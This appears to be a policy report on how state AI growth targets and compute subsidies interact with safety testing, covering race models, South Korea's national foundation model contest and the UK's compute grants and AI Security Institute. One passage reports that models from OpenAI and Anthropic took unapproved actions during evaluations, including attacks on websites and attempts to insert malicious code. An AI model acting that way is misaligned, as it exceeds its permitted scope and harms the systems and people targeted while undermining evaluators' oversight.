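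Subsidising the more careful developer does not reliably improve safety. It is the safer choice if the rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. But if the developer is more careful because it expects a disaster to harm it more, subsidising the less careful one is often safer. A developer that fears disaster keeps up its safety work under pressure, while a less worried rival reduces its safety work when it falls behind.

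These results come from solving the model by computer at many chosen values. Jensen and colleagues describe them as robust observations, not proofs. They do not estimate θ for real systems. The closest evidence they offer is an earlier finding that language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improve similarly as the models grow. This hints at a low θ, but it concerns everyday behaviour more than dangerous capabilities.

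Because testing depends on people as well as chips, it could also respond less to cheap compute than performance does, which would mean a low α. If α were 0.25 and β 0.5, cheaper compute would start to do harm at a θ of 0.5 instead of 1.

### A worked example

A simpler model, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how a target could enter a race. Each of n firms spends a share x of its budget on speed and the remaining 1 − x on safety. A firm's probability of winning is its speed share divided by the sum of all the firms' speed shares. If it wins, it succeeds safely with probability 1 − x. The prize is worth 1.

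If the other firms' speed shares add up to S, a firm with speed share x has an expected payoff of x(1 − x)/(x + S). The payoff is highest where (1 − 2x)(x + S) = x(1 − x). All n firms are alike, so S = (n − 1)x, which gives x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1). The safety share, 1 − x, is 0.67 with two firms and 0.56 with five, and it approaches 0.5 as more firms join.

In one scenario, a government with a growth target pays each firm 0.1, a tenth of the prize's value, per unit of speed. In another, a different government pays the same amount per unit of safety.

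| Reward | Safety share, two firms | Safety share, five firms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 per unit of speed | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 per unit of safety | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The speed reward does more than three times as much damage with five firms as with two. A firm with a one-in-five chance of winning the prize has less to lose from an unsafe win, so the certain payment from the state matters more to it. If a government pays both rewards at once, they cancel out, because every firm then collects 0.1 however it divides its budget.

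The form of the reward also matters. Suppose the state gives a bonus of 0.5 to whichever of two firms comes first, instead of a subsidy per unit. The safety share falls from 0.67 to 0.50. If the state pays the bonus only for a safe win, the share stays at 0.67, because the larger prize makes winning and safety more valuable in the same proportion.

If one of the two firms commits to a speed share of 0.20, the other's best response is to reduce its own from 0.33 to 0.29. But if a public developer with an equal budget and a speed share of 0.10 joins as a third competitor, the two private firms raise theirs to 0.36. The chance of an unsafe winner still falls slightly, from 33.3 to 32.8 per cent, because the careful public developer sometimes wins. If the public developer's speed share is 0.20, the chance rises to 34.0 per cent. In this example, a public entrant lowers the risk only if it is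 much more cautious than its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the opposite response from private firms, so this part of the case for public entry depends on how one models the race.

### Work that a target doesn't measure

A government can count GPUs and investment much more easily than it can judge a safety test. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study this kind of problem, in which an employer pays a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. Their leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but might also spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't cover.

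In the simplest version, effort on any task is equally tiring, so the worker puts extra effort wherever it pays most. If only one of two tasks earns a bonus, the worker neglects the other. If the employer needs both done, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. This assumes the worker will do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home repair contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. A builder rewarded for speed might neglect the details.

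The best bonus for the measured task rises with B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little extra effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ measures whether work on one task makes the other harder, and C₂₂ measures how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The bonus should be smaller if the tasks compete for the same time, which makes C₁₂ positive, and larger if doing one makes the other easier, which makes C₁₂ negative. Whether a growth target crowds out testing therefore depends on whether developers' capability work and safety work compete for the same people and chips or help each other.

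In a national programme, the argument applies first to the officials with a target to meet and then to the developers they support. At both stages, a target can draw effort away from safety testing even if nobody decides that testing is unimportant.

The case for simply rewarding safety is weaker when safety is hard to measure. The worked example assumes that a government can observe each unit of safety and pay for it. In practice, the government might count tests or hours instead. A developer could respond by running many cheap automated tests and spending less on elicitation, which is harder for an outsider to judge.

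Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two alternatives to a bonus. An employer can restrict the activities that compete with the neglected task, or give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. For AI, a government could forbid release before certain tests are complete, or give the testing to an institute with no growth target. But if officials judged the developer mainly on its release date, the conflict would return when the testers asked for more time.

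### How much depends on the assumptions

Small changes to the two-firm example move the safety share by more than the state's reward of 0.1 does. These figures are also illustrations.

| Change to the two-firm example | Safety share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| The loser gets half the value of a rival's safe win | 0.80 |
| A disaster costs each firm 1, the value of the prize | 0.80 |
| A disaster costs 1, but only to the firm that causes it | 0.83 |
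| Safety work also improves the product, a fifth as much as speed work does | 0.83 |

A race with a single winner gives firms the most reason to hurry. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the Armstrong model with a promise by developers to donate part of any enormous profits. Losers value some of what the winner gives away, so the promise has the same effect as reducing enmity. If the winner gives away half the prize, and firms regard the donation as half as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls by a third and a leader with a small advantage chooses a safety level 50% higher. AI developers already share the market to some extent, since several earn money at once. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing may overestimate the gains from winning. If so, governments that treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which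 racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, may be creating the pressure to race themselves.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage. Being first can also be a disadvantage, so firms may instead hold back and learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's risk. Premature deployment becomes more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. A subsidy for early deployment would make things worse where firms are already rushing, but it might correct a real problem where they are all waiting.

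The worked example assumes a fixed budget and deals only in shares, so doubling both firms' chips changes nothing in it. It can represent a target that changes how a firm uses its resources, but not a large grant. For grants, the results of Bueno de Mesquita and Jensen and their colleagues are a better guide. The outcome depends on the number of firms in one model and on the difficulty of keeping a capable system safe (θ) in the other. A government would have to know both, but neither the critical number of firms nor θ has an agreed value.

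Firms are more careful when a disaster would harm everyone than when it would do them no harm, but less careful than when it would harm only the firm responsible. If a disaster harms everyone, losing the race doesn't protect a firm from it.

The example with a shared cost of 1 also has a critical number of firms. A firm's expected payoff is 0.20 with two firms, zero with three and −0.09 with four. A fourth firm still prefers to stay in, because the other three would race without it and its expected payoff would fall to −0.25.

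Researchers disagree about whether a larger shared danger leads to restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose capabilities can run ahead of a slowly rising safety threshold. The further ahead they run, the greater the danger. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels either is possible, and at high levels the firms can keep their capabilities in line with the threshold, but racing is no longer an equilibrium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that firms may race even towards a catastrophe that destroys them all, because the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. The results differ partly because the papers assume different prizes. Firms that earn continuing profits have something to lose by rushing, whereas a firm that expects to lose everything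 to a rival does not.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes an exception for private liability, which it argues can deter unsafe deployment if lawmakers design it well. This fits the example, where moving the cost from everyone to the responsible firm raises the safety share. But a real firm can't pay damages greater than its own value, so liability probably works better for medium-sized harms.

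**Targets as simple rewards.** Real targets rarely work like a steady payment per unit. A developer just short of a milestone may have a strong reason to hurry, while one that is far behind or has already passed it may have none. A target based on rank resembles the bonus for coming first, which cut the safety share to 0.50 in the example. An adoption target might not reward faster development at all if customers can meet it with an existing model.

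### When safety work helps the product

The outlook in all these models improves if safety also attracts customers. In the worked example, suppose that each unit of safety work adds a fraction k as much to a firm's chance of winning as a unit of speed work does. With two firms, the speed share becomes (1 − 3k)/(3 − 3k). It reaches zero when k is one-third, so both firms put everything into safety even though speed work still adds three times as much to their chance of winning. This is an extreme result from a very simple model, but it shows that safety work can compete for a firm's resources without being as commercially useful as capability work.

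Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example, since few people would buy a fast one that crashes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses the mechanism for companies that build products on another company's model. These companies lose money when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for access to a safer one, and the provider earns back part of its safety spending. Competition among these customers generally increases the provider's safety investment. A programme that helps many companies use AI could encourage this kind of competition, which is different from a race between developers.

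The effect probably doesn't extend to every kind of safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead developers to spend considerably on preventing many types of accident, partly because that spending is hard to separate from improving the product. But it argues that they neglect research into unlikely catastrophes, citing reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence. A hospital will notice if a model invents drug doses, but it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon, because most of that harm would fall on other people.

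A growth target, such as one for AI adoption, may increase testing for reliability, which customers want, without increasing testing for dangerous capabilities. If both kinds of testing need the same evaluators, testing for dangerous capabilities could even decrease.

### Should a government favour a few developers?

The theoretical case for concentration is that developers have less reason to rush when there are fewer of them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that adding developers makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger, at a given research effort, doesn't depend on how many there are. If each extra developer adds its own danger, individual research efforts can fall, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

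Gan also separates the risk caused by the desire to beat rivals from the risk caused by each developer bearing only part of the danger it creates. With three developers, racing takes them through the most dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research effort. Rivalry accounts for about 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and about 44 per cent if that chance is 25 per cent. Both chances of catastrophe are assumptions, not measurements, and rivalry's share is an average of two ways of calculating it. In this model, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Devoting more compute to safety also does less than slowing the race.

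A government can't easily use these results to justify a national champion, however, because what matters is the number of developers in the whole race. Merging three domestic competitors into one removes two developers, but building a new champion to challenge companies abroad adds one, even though it concentrates compute at home. Backing one company may still be safer than bringing ten new developers to the frontier. But ten small companies with too few chips to train a frontier model aren't in that race, and spreading the chips among them might add less pressure than creating a single serious contender.

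A subsidy's effect on safety also depends on how far ahead the favoured company is. Support for a developer already in front may let it slow down, while support for one close behind may push both to cut corners. The subsidy that looks safest is therefore one for the leading company, which needs it least and, for most countries, is foreign. Governments that want to reach a certain rank in AI capability are more likely to fund a domestic developer that is trying to catch up.

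Concentration also creates risks that a speed–safety split leaves out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a warning that one company with a decisive advantage could turn economic dominance into political control. Officials who depended on such a company to meet their target would also find it hard to insist on tests.

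## South Korea's state contest for GPUs

In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five consortia to build foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) using domestic technology. LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage led the five. The government promised them a combined 200 billion won (about $150 million) in chips, data and other help, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*. Resources were split almost equally at first, but the ministry planned to eliminate the weakest about every six months until two national champions were left.

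### From five teams to three

LG AI Research won the first round in January 2026 with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7. The ministry eliminated NC AI, which came last, and disqualified Naver Cloud because its model contained ready-made encoders, the components that process images and sound. Teams could use open-source tools but had to train their models from newly initialised weights, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) say in the SemiAnalysis newsletter article *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that the encoders came from Alibaba's Qwen models and that officials settled this rule only after the teams had submitted their work.

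That left one team fewer than planned, so the ministry held an extra competition and admitted Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees. It eliminated Motif too on 18 August 2026. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are still competing. 조 (2026) reports in *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진* that the ministry plans to choose the final two in the third round, in mid-February 2027.

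### What the survivors receive

In the first round, the government rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. It also bought training data for all the teams, gave each about $2 million to buy more data, and offered each about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad. According to Kan and colleagues, only Upstage took the recruitment money.

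State support rose from 768 Nvidia B200 chips per team in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second half. 서울신문's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026) puts the cost of renting 1,000 chips for six months at about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won for all three. If all four second-round teams had their full 768, the contest used 3,072 chips before Motif was eliminated and about 3,000 afterwards, so the ministry gave each remaining team about 30 per cent more without adding chips overall.

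The contest is separate from the purchase of 13,000 GPUs for 1.46 trillion won, though their purposes overlap. The OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026) lists 7,656 B200s at NHN Cloud, 2,424 B200s at Kakao and 3,056 of the older H200s at Naver Cloud. The three companies keep some for their own use, and about 10,450 are for government-led projects, including the contest. Universities, research institutes and companies can apply for time on these, so access is less concentrated than the number of operators suggests. The contest would use less than 30 per cent of the GPUs for government-led projects even if all its chips came from them.

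State-provided GPUs matter far more to some teams than to others. At the ministry's rental price, six months' use of 768 B200s would cost about 31 billion won ($23 million), more than the $17 million Motif had raised from investors. SK Telecom, by contrast, belongs to a group planning 5 gigawatts of data centres.

Losing the contest also hurts companies in ways beyond missing out on GPUs. *논란 이어진 ‘국대 AI’ 판 바꾼다…탈락 기업의 낙인효과만 남을까* (조 and 민, 2026) describes stigma and falling share prices for eliminated companies. A large company with plenty of its own GPUs might therefore still feel pressure to focus on whatever the judges reward.

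### Where safety enters the score

Both rounds gave 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to experts and 25 to users. The ministry changed what went into each part.

| Component | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks | 20 points for common tests, 10 for tests specific to each team's goals | 25 points for an outside capability index |
| Tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body | 10 points | 15 points |
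| Experts | 35 points, from 10 specialists | 35 points, from 10 specialists, including 15 for spreading AI through industry |
| Users | 25 points, from 49 specialist users | 15 points from 49 specialist users, 10 from 185 members of the public |

In round one, the NIA's tests covered safety, mathematics, reasoning, long texts and reliability. The tests were worth 10 points out of 100, so safety was worth 2 points if the five subjects counted equally. SK Telecom and LG tied for the top NIA score with 9.2 out of 10.

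The NIA's share rose to 15 points in round two, according to 세계일보's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…한국 AI 글로벌 3위*. Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026) lists the component's subjects as Korean language, suitability to context, safety and reliability. If the points were split equally, safety would be worth just under 4, so its weight probably rose, although the actual split may differ.

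Experts could also reward safety. They praised LG for how it manages its model's risks, but the best and worst teams' total expert scores were only 2.4 points apart.

A few points could still have decided the second round. *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) reports that LG had the lowest benchmark score and the highest expert score. Kan and colleagues ranked Motif first on benchmarks and last with both experts and users. Motif therefore led LG by 4.0 points on benchmarks and trailed it by 2.4 with experts and by at most 5.0 with users, the gap between first and last place. So LG can have finished at most 3.4 points ahead. LG could have lost its place through a very poor safety result, but only if Motif had done much better on the same questions.

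A minimum safety standard would give teams a stronger reason to test, and the ministry has shown it is willing to enforce minimum standards. Naver Cloud had enough points to advance but lost its place because of its encoders. The ministry appears to have announced no equivalent rule for safety in either round, so a team could do badly on safety and make up the points by being popular with users.

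### Why the highest-scoring model lost

The outside index in round two was the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and similar abilities. Motif had the highest score, 47, but finished last overall. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31.

Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung attributed this mainly to lower usability. Asia Business Daily also notes that a composite index can change a lot depending on which tests it includes, and that the NIA's tests are a better measure of how models perform in Korean. The ministry did not accuse Motif of cheating. Some in the industry suspected that a team had trained its model to do well on the index, but Ryu said the testing company had found no sign of systematic memorisation.

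That answer doesn't fully settle the matter. 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*, quotes an industry source who points out that the company sees only a model's answers, which can't show how a team trained it. Safety benchmarks have the same problem, since a team could train its model to refuse a known set of dangerous questions without making it much safer against others.

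Sources disagree about what decided the result. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) says user scores had the greatest influence, whereas Ryu said the public's scores were not decisive. Both could be right, because members of the public controlled only 10 of the 25 user points. Kan and colleagues object that the user tests weren't blind, so famous companies may have had an advantage, and that experts graded vague qualities such as "ecosystem impact". Motif accepted its elimination but filed an objection nine days later, according to *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* (유, 2026).

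The contest rewards more than capability. Experts and users together award 60 points, which gives teams a reason to build something that works reliably for customers. That probably encourages testing for reliability more than for dangerous capabilities.

### The targets behind the contest

The project originally aimed for a model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the best one released anywhere in the previous six months, according to 세계일보's *‘독파모’ 산업특화 재편… 챗GPT 맞설 프런티어 모델 키운다*. In August 2026 the leading models scored between 61 and 63 points on the Artificial Analysis index, so a Korean model needed roughly 58 to 60 to meet that target. Motif reached about 75 per cent of the top score. Upstage, the highest scorer among the companies still in the contest, reached 59 per cent.

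The contest also serves South Korea's goal of becoming one of the top three countries in AI. Announcing the August results, the ministry said Korea was third, behind the United States and China, and that the gap between the best Korean model and the world leader had narrowed from 19 to 16 points since round one, according to 오마이뉴스's *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. The 16-point gap was for Motif's model, which the ministry eliminated the same day, even though the gap for Upstage, which advanced, was 26 points.

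Ryu has called the project the pursuit of a moving target and said that the ministry must adjust its goals at each stage. This makes delay riskier for a team, because a rival may release a better model and raise the standard while the team is still testing its finished one. No team has said publicly that it shortened a safety test for this reason, so the effect on testing remains an inference.

### The AI Basic Act and the safety institute

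South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026, a week after the first-round results. It combines support for the AI industry with rules on AI risks. Companies whose systems are trained with more than a set amount of compute must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science minister on what they have done.

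The threshold is 10²⁶ operations of cumulative training compute, and the Act's enforcement decree also sets conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is. A team using only the contest's chips is unlikely to reach the threshold. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 1,000 chips running continuously for six months would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a seventh of the threshold. Lower-precision arithmetic might double the total, and a large company could add its own chips. A start-up relying on the state's chips would still fall well short, so the Act's duty to assess and reduce risks would not apply to it, though other parts could.

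The penalties are also small. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won (about $23,000), less than the roughly 40 million won the ministry pays to rent a single B200 for six months. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company threatened with elimination therefore has much more to lose from a poor score than from a fine, although an investigation could damage its reputation.

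The same ministry runs the contest, pursues the national rank and receives the safety reports. The multitask argument is a reason to give testing to a separate body, and South Korea has one. Its AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. The safety institute evaluates models, studies risks and works with similar institutes abroad, but it is a research body, not a regulator, and cannot stop a model's release.

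The institute also awards no points in the contest. The safety questions that counted towards the score were part of the NIA's tests. The institute's staff may have advised the NIA or tested some models separately, but teams didn't need the institute's approval to advance.

### What the teams have published about testing

There is little public information about the teams' safety work. LG has the most evidence of such work. The experts praised its risk management, and its K-EXAONE 2.0 model ranked ninth in the world on a measure of how well models avoid inventing facts, though this measures reliability more than dangerous capabilities. After the second round, all three surviving teams described their plans in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (안 and 서, 2026). LG emphasised frontier performance, SK Telecom wider use in industry and daily life, and Upstage practical use and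 more Asian languages. None of them mentioned safety testing.

LG's next release is an example of how a contest can direct a developer's effort. LG scored lowest on benchmarks in August. In November it opened K-EXAONE 2.5 to outside developers and reported an improvement of more than 70 per cent across 24 benchmarks in eight weeks. The model's score on one test of office automation rose from 16.9 to 74.6. LG also cut the supported languages from ten to two. This suggests that the second-round result influenced LG's decision to lead the announcement with benchmark scores.

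LG says it will apply the same training methods to its third-round model, which it aims to finish by January 2027 (The Korea Times, *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge*, 2026). That leaves several weeks at most before the February evaluation. The coverage includes capability scores for K-EXAONE 2.5 but no safety results or figures for the days or chips LG spent on safety tests. Launch reports are a poor guide to everything a company has tested, so these omissions don't show that LG tested less. According to the coverage, though, LG responded quickly to the part of the score where it was weakest, which makes the score's small weight on safety more important.

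Of the five original contestants, only Naver had a safety framework among the twelve that METR compared. The ministry removed Naver from the contest for reasons unrelated to safety, and the published scoring gave no separate points for having a safety framework. The sample is small, and Naver can keep its framework without the state's GPUs.

The start-ups Upstage and Motif received the same number of chips in round two, but only Upstage now has state support. Researchers could check whether the two companies test their next models differently as a result. They would need the dates of finished checkpoints, safety tests and releases, which the teams don't appear to publish. With only two companies, differences in strategy or funding could also explain any change.

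### Round three and Frontier AI

The ministry is still discussing the scoring weights for the third round with the three teams, some of which want benchmarks to count for less. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) reports proposals from academics and industry specialists for a wider range of benchmarks and clearer measures of usability, including response times and running costs. One of them, Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University, warns that too much weight on an outside index would steer the national budget towards a foreign leaderboard. None of the proposals includes a minimum safety score.

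The ministry has meanwhile concluded that the contest can't produce a frontier model, because splitting chips among several teams slows each of them down and successive evaluations take time. It now plans a separate project, Frontier AI, with 4.7 trillion won of public money. 조 breaks this down into 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, 800 billion won for data and 25 billion won, about 0.5 per cent of the total, to attract 20 researchers from abroad.

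Parliament passed the science ministry's 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. It includes 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and skilled people, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대* notes that the ministry released only about two pages of explanation, which makes it hard to tell whether any of the money will pay for safety testing.

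Ryu considers it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. He told 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, that matching the best Chinese models is a reasonable goal if private investors contribute as much as the state. The ministry hasn't decided which companies will take part. The contest's two finalists may get some preference, but Ryu says other companies, including start-ups, must have a fair chance.

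Frontier AI would make testing for dangerous capabilities far more important, because a model that can find software vulnerabilities for defenders can also find them for attackers. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that the government had added the frontier AI project partly because the contest's models couldn't meet new cybersecurity threats, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속…프런티어 AI는 별도 추가*. His concern followed the release of Anthropic's Mythos, which found old software vulnerabilities on its own.

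The new project would probably also cross the AI Basic Act's compute threshold. 10,000 Vera Rubin chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in just over four months, even if each were no faster than a B200. The state also plans to invest in exchange for equity, which would give it more influence over the developer than lending chips does. It could use that influence to insist on thorough testing before release, but as a shareholder it would also have a financial interest in the model's early success.

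## The United Kingdom's growth policy and its testing institute

Britain has no AI developer on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, and its government isn't trying to create one. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs in July 2026 that ministers did not want to spend heavily on a frontier language model (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). They back selected fields such as computer vision and drug discovery, and put most of their effort into spreading the use of AI. Britain also has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes as the world's best-funded government AI body. Most British growth money therefore goes to companies other than the frontier developers whose models AISI mainly tests.

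### The growth programme

The government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. It committed £1 billion to make the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers, at least 20 times larger by 2030, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). AIRR's two main machines are Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel chips. In June 2026, the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) announced another supercomputer for £750 million, of which £400 million is for specialised chips. This is partly to give British chip designers an early customer.

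The British compute target is a fixed quantity, unlike South Korea's goal of a place in the top three, which moves whenever a rival improves. Officials can meet the British target by buying and installing chips. Meeting it does not require anyone to release a model by a certain date, so the target itself gives developers little reason to shorten a test.

The UK government counts £28 billion of confirmed private investment in the AI Growth Zones for data centres, and Narayan told MPs that almost none of the finance was public. Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025), a transcript of a Commons debate, lists planned zones in north and south Wales, Oxfordshire and the north-east of England. Scotland has one too.

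The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, pointed out to Narayan that many of the companies that benefit are American. He cited Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, who argued that the zones give American companies cut-price electricity. Narayan replied that Britain could not build its own companies without computing capacity at home. He also said that 70 to 75 per cent of a data centre's value goes to chips, which other countries make. This resembles the earlier example of a foreign company owning a country's new chips.

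In its October 2026 Budget, the government promised a Data Centre Covenant, a set of standards for strategic data centres. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) mentions what the sites contribute to communities and British economic interests, but not the models that run there.

### Who gets public compute

Researchers and companies can apply for time on the public machines through the four routes below. The OECD describes the first three, and Sovereign AI runs the fourth.

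| Route | Intended users | Maximum award |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | first-time users from universities or industry | 10,000 GPU hours over three months |
| Rapid Access | small and medium-sized companies with early products | 20,000 GPU hours over three months |
| Innovator | larger research partnerships | 150,000 GPU hours over six months |
| Sovereign AI | a small number of "strategically significant" start-ups | 1 million GPU hours |

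According to *Offer Beyond Investment*, Sovereign AI judges applicants on four criteria: relevance to British capability, a path to growth, technical quality and ambition, and a real need for compute. Applicants must also do substantial AI research in the United Kingdom.

Demand far exceeds supply. In the first three months, more than 200 applicants asked for over 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million hours a year if every chip ran continuously, so meeting these requests would take the whole machine about 17 months. Sovereign AI responded by doubling the compute it sets aside for start-ups.

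The fund's best-known recipient is Callosum, its first equity investment. Sovereign AI does not name the companies that won compute grants in its account of the offer, so outsiders would have to identify those companies before finding out what they have tested.

Start-ups with compute grants can also apply for the visa scheme, even if the fund owns no shares in them. The scheme refunds application fees, the health surcharge and the cost of priority processing. The visas therefore seem to be faster mostly because the government pays for an existing priority service.

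### No testing condition found

No rule appears to require companies that receive public compute to accept safety testing. Sovereign AI says that they undergo due diligence and should comply with all applicable laws, including copyright law, but none of its four criteria concerns safety. For the other routes, the OECD mentions that projects must take place in Britain, aim to benefit the country and follow subsidy rules. Britain has no law requiring frontier developers to test their models, so agreeing to obey the law does not commit a company to testing. Individual grant agreements may contain further terms, but Sovereign AI does not advertise any.

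The missing condition matters less than it would in a programme that funded frontier models. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and the 40 per cent efficiency used in the South Korean estimate, a grant of 1 million GPU hours would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a seventieth of the AI Basic Act's threshold. The whole of Isambard-AI would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, which is also below the threshold. A public resource 20 times larger could exceed the threshold if the government gave enough of it to one company.

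Training compute doesn't fully measure how dangerous a model is. A start-up could use a small fraction of a grant to adapt an open-weight model, which anyone can download, for biology or cyberattacks. Sovereign AI's priority areas include life sciences and "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses. Making safety testing a condition of grants in those areas alone would cover much of the risk without burdening every applicant.

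The government does pay start-ups to make AI safer. Sovereign AI has a procurement scheme worth up to £180 million, and one of its first four challenges is to find a way to assess and reduce the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Trust and assurance is also a priority for compute grants. However, companies that receive compute grants have no stated obligation to use the safety tools that the government funds.

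Because so many start-ups applied to the compute scheme, researchers have a rare chance to compare the testing done by winners with that done by applicants who narrowly missed out. They would need each company's name, score and testing record, and Sovereign AI could ask for the testing records in the application.

### The AI Security Institute

The government set up the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, developers agreed to let the institute test models before release. The agreement was voluntary, and Computer Weekly reported that within a year a parliamentary committee was worried by suggestions that the institute could not get access to unreleased models.

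Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) contains the ministerial statement on the institute's change of name. Ministers described the institute's job as studying "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech are outside its remit. Ministers said these security risks had always been the team's priorities, so the new name is weak evidence of any cut in testing for dangerous capabilities.

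The institute publishes some of its findings. In August 2026 it announced that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unapproved actions during evaluations, including attacks on websites and attempts to insert malicious code, according to *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, an article on the Greek news site Reporter.gr.

AISI can advise ministers and developers, but it is not a regulator and cannot demand access to a model or block its release. It can download open-weight models such as China's Kimi K3 and test them without permission, but only once they are available to everyone else too. For closed models, it needs the developer's agreement and may still get too little time to test them thoroughly.

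### Losing access and getting it back

In September 2026 the institute lost access to some of the most important new models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

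Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A US official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost all access.

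On 12 October, Narayan announced that testing had resumed and that the models included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a Telegraph report that he had lobbied for the change. Asked whether the change would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

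The stated reason for withholding those models from the institute in September was that a foreign government wanted to see them first, not a growth target or a hurried launch. Most models of AI races leave out this cause. A larger budget would not have got the institute access, and a British law requiring it might not have either. If Washington forbade a company to share a model that Britain required it to share, the company might not sell it in Britain.

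### The October 2026 Budget

Four days before the Budget of 28 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gave these figures for its main AI security and sovereign AI spending:

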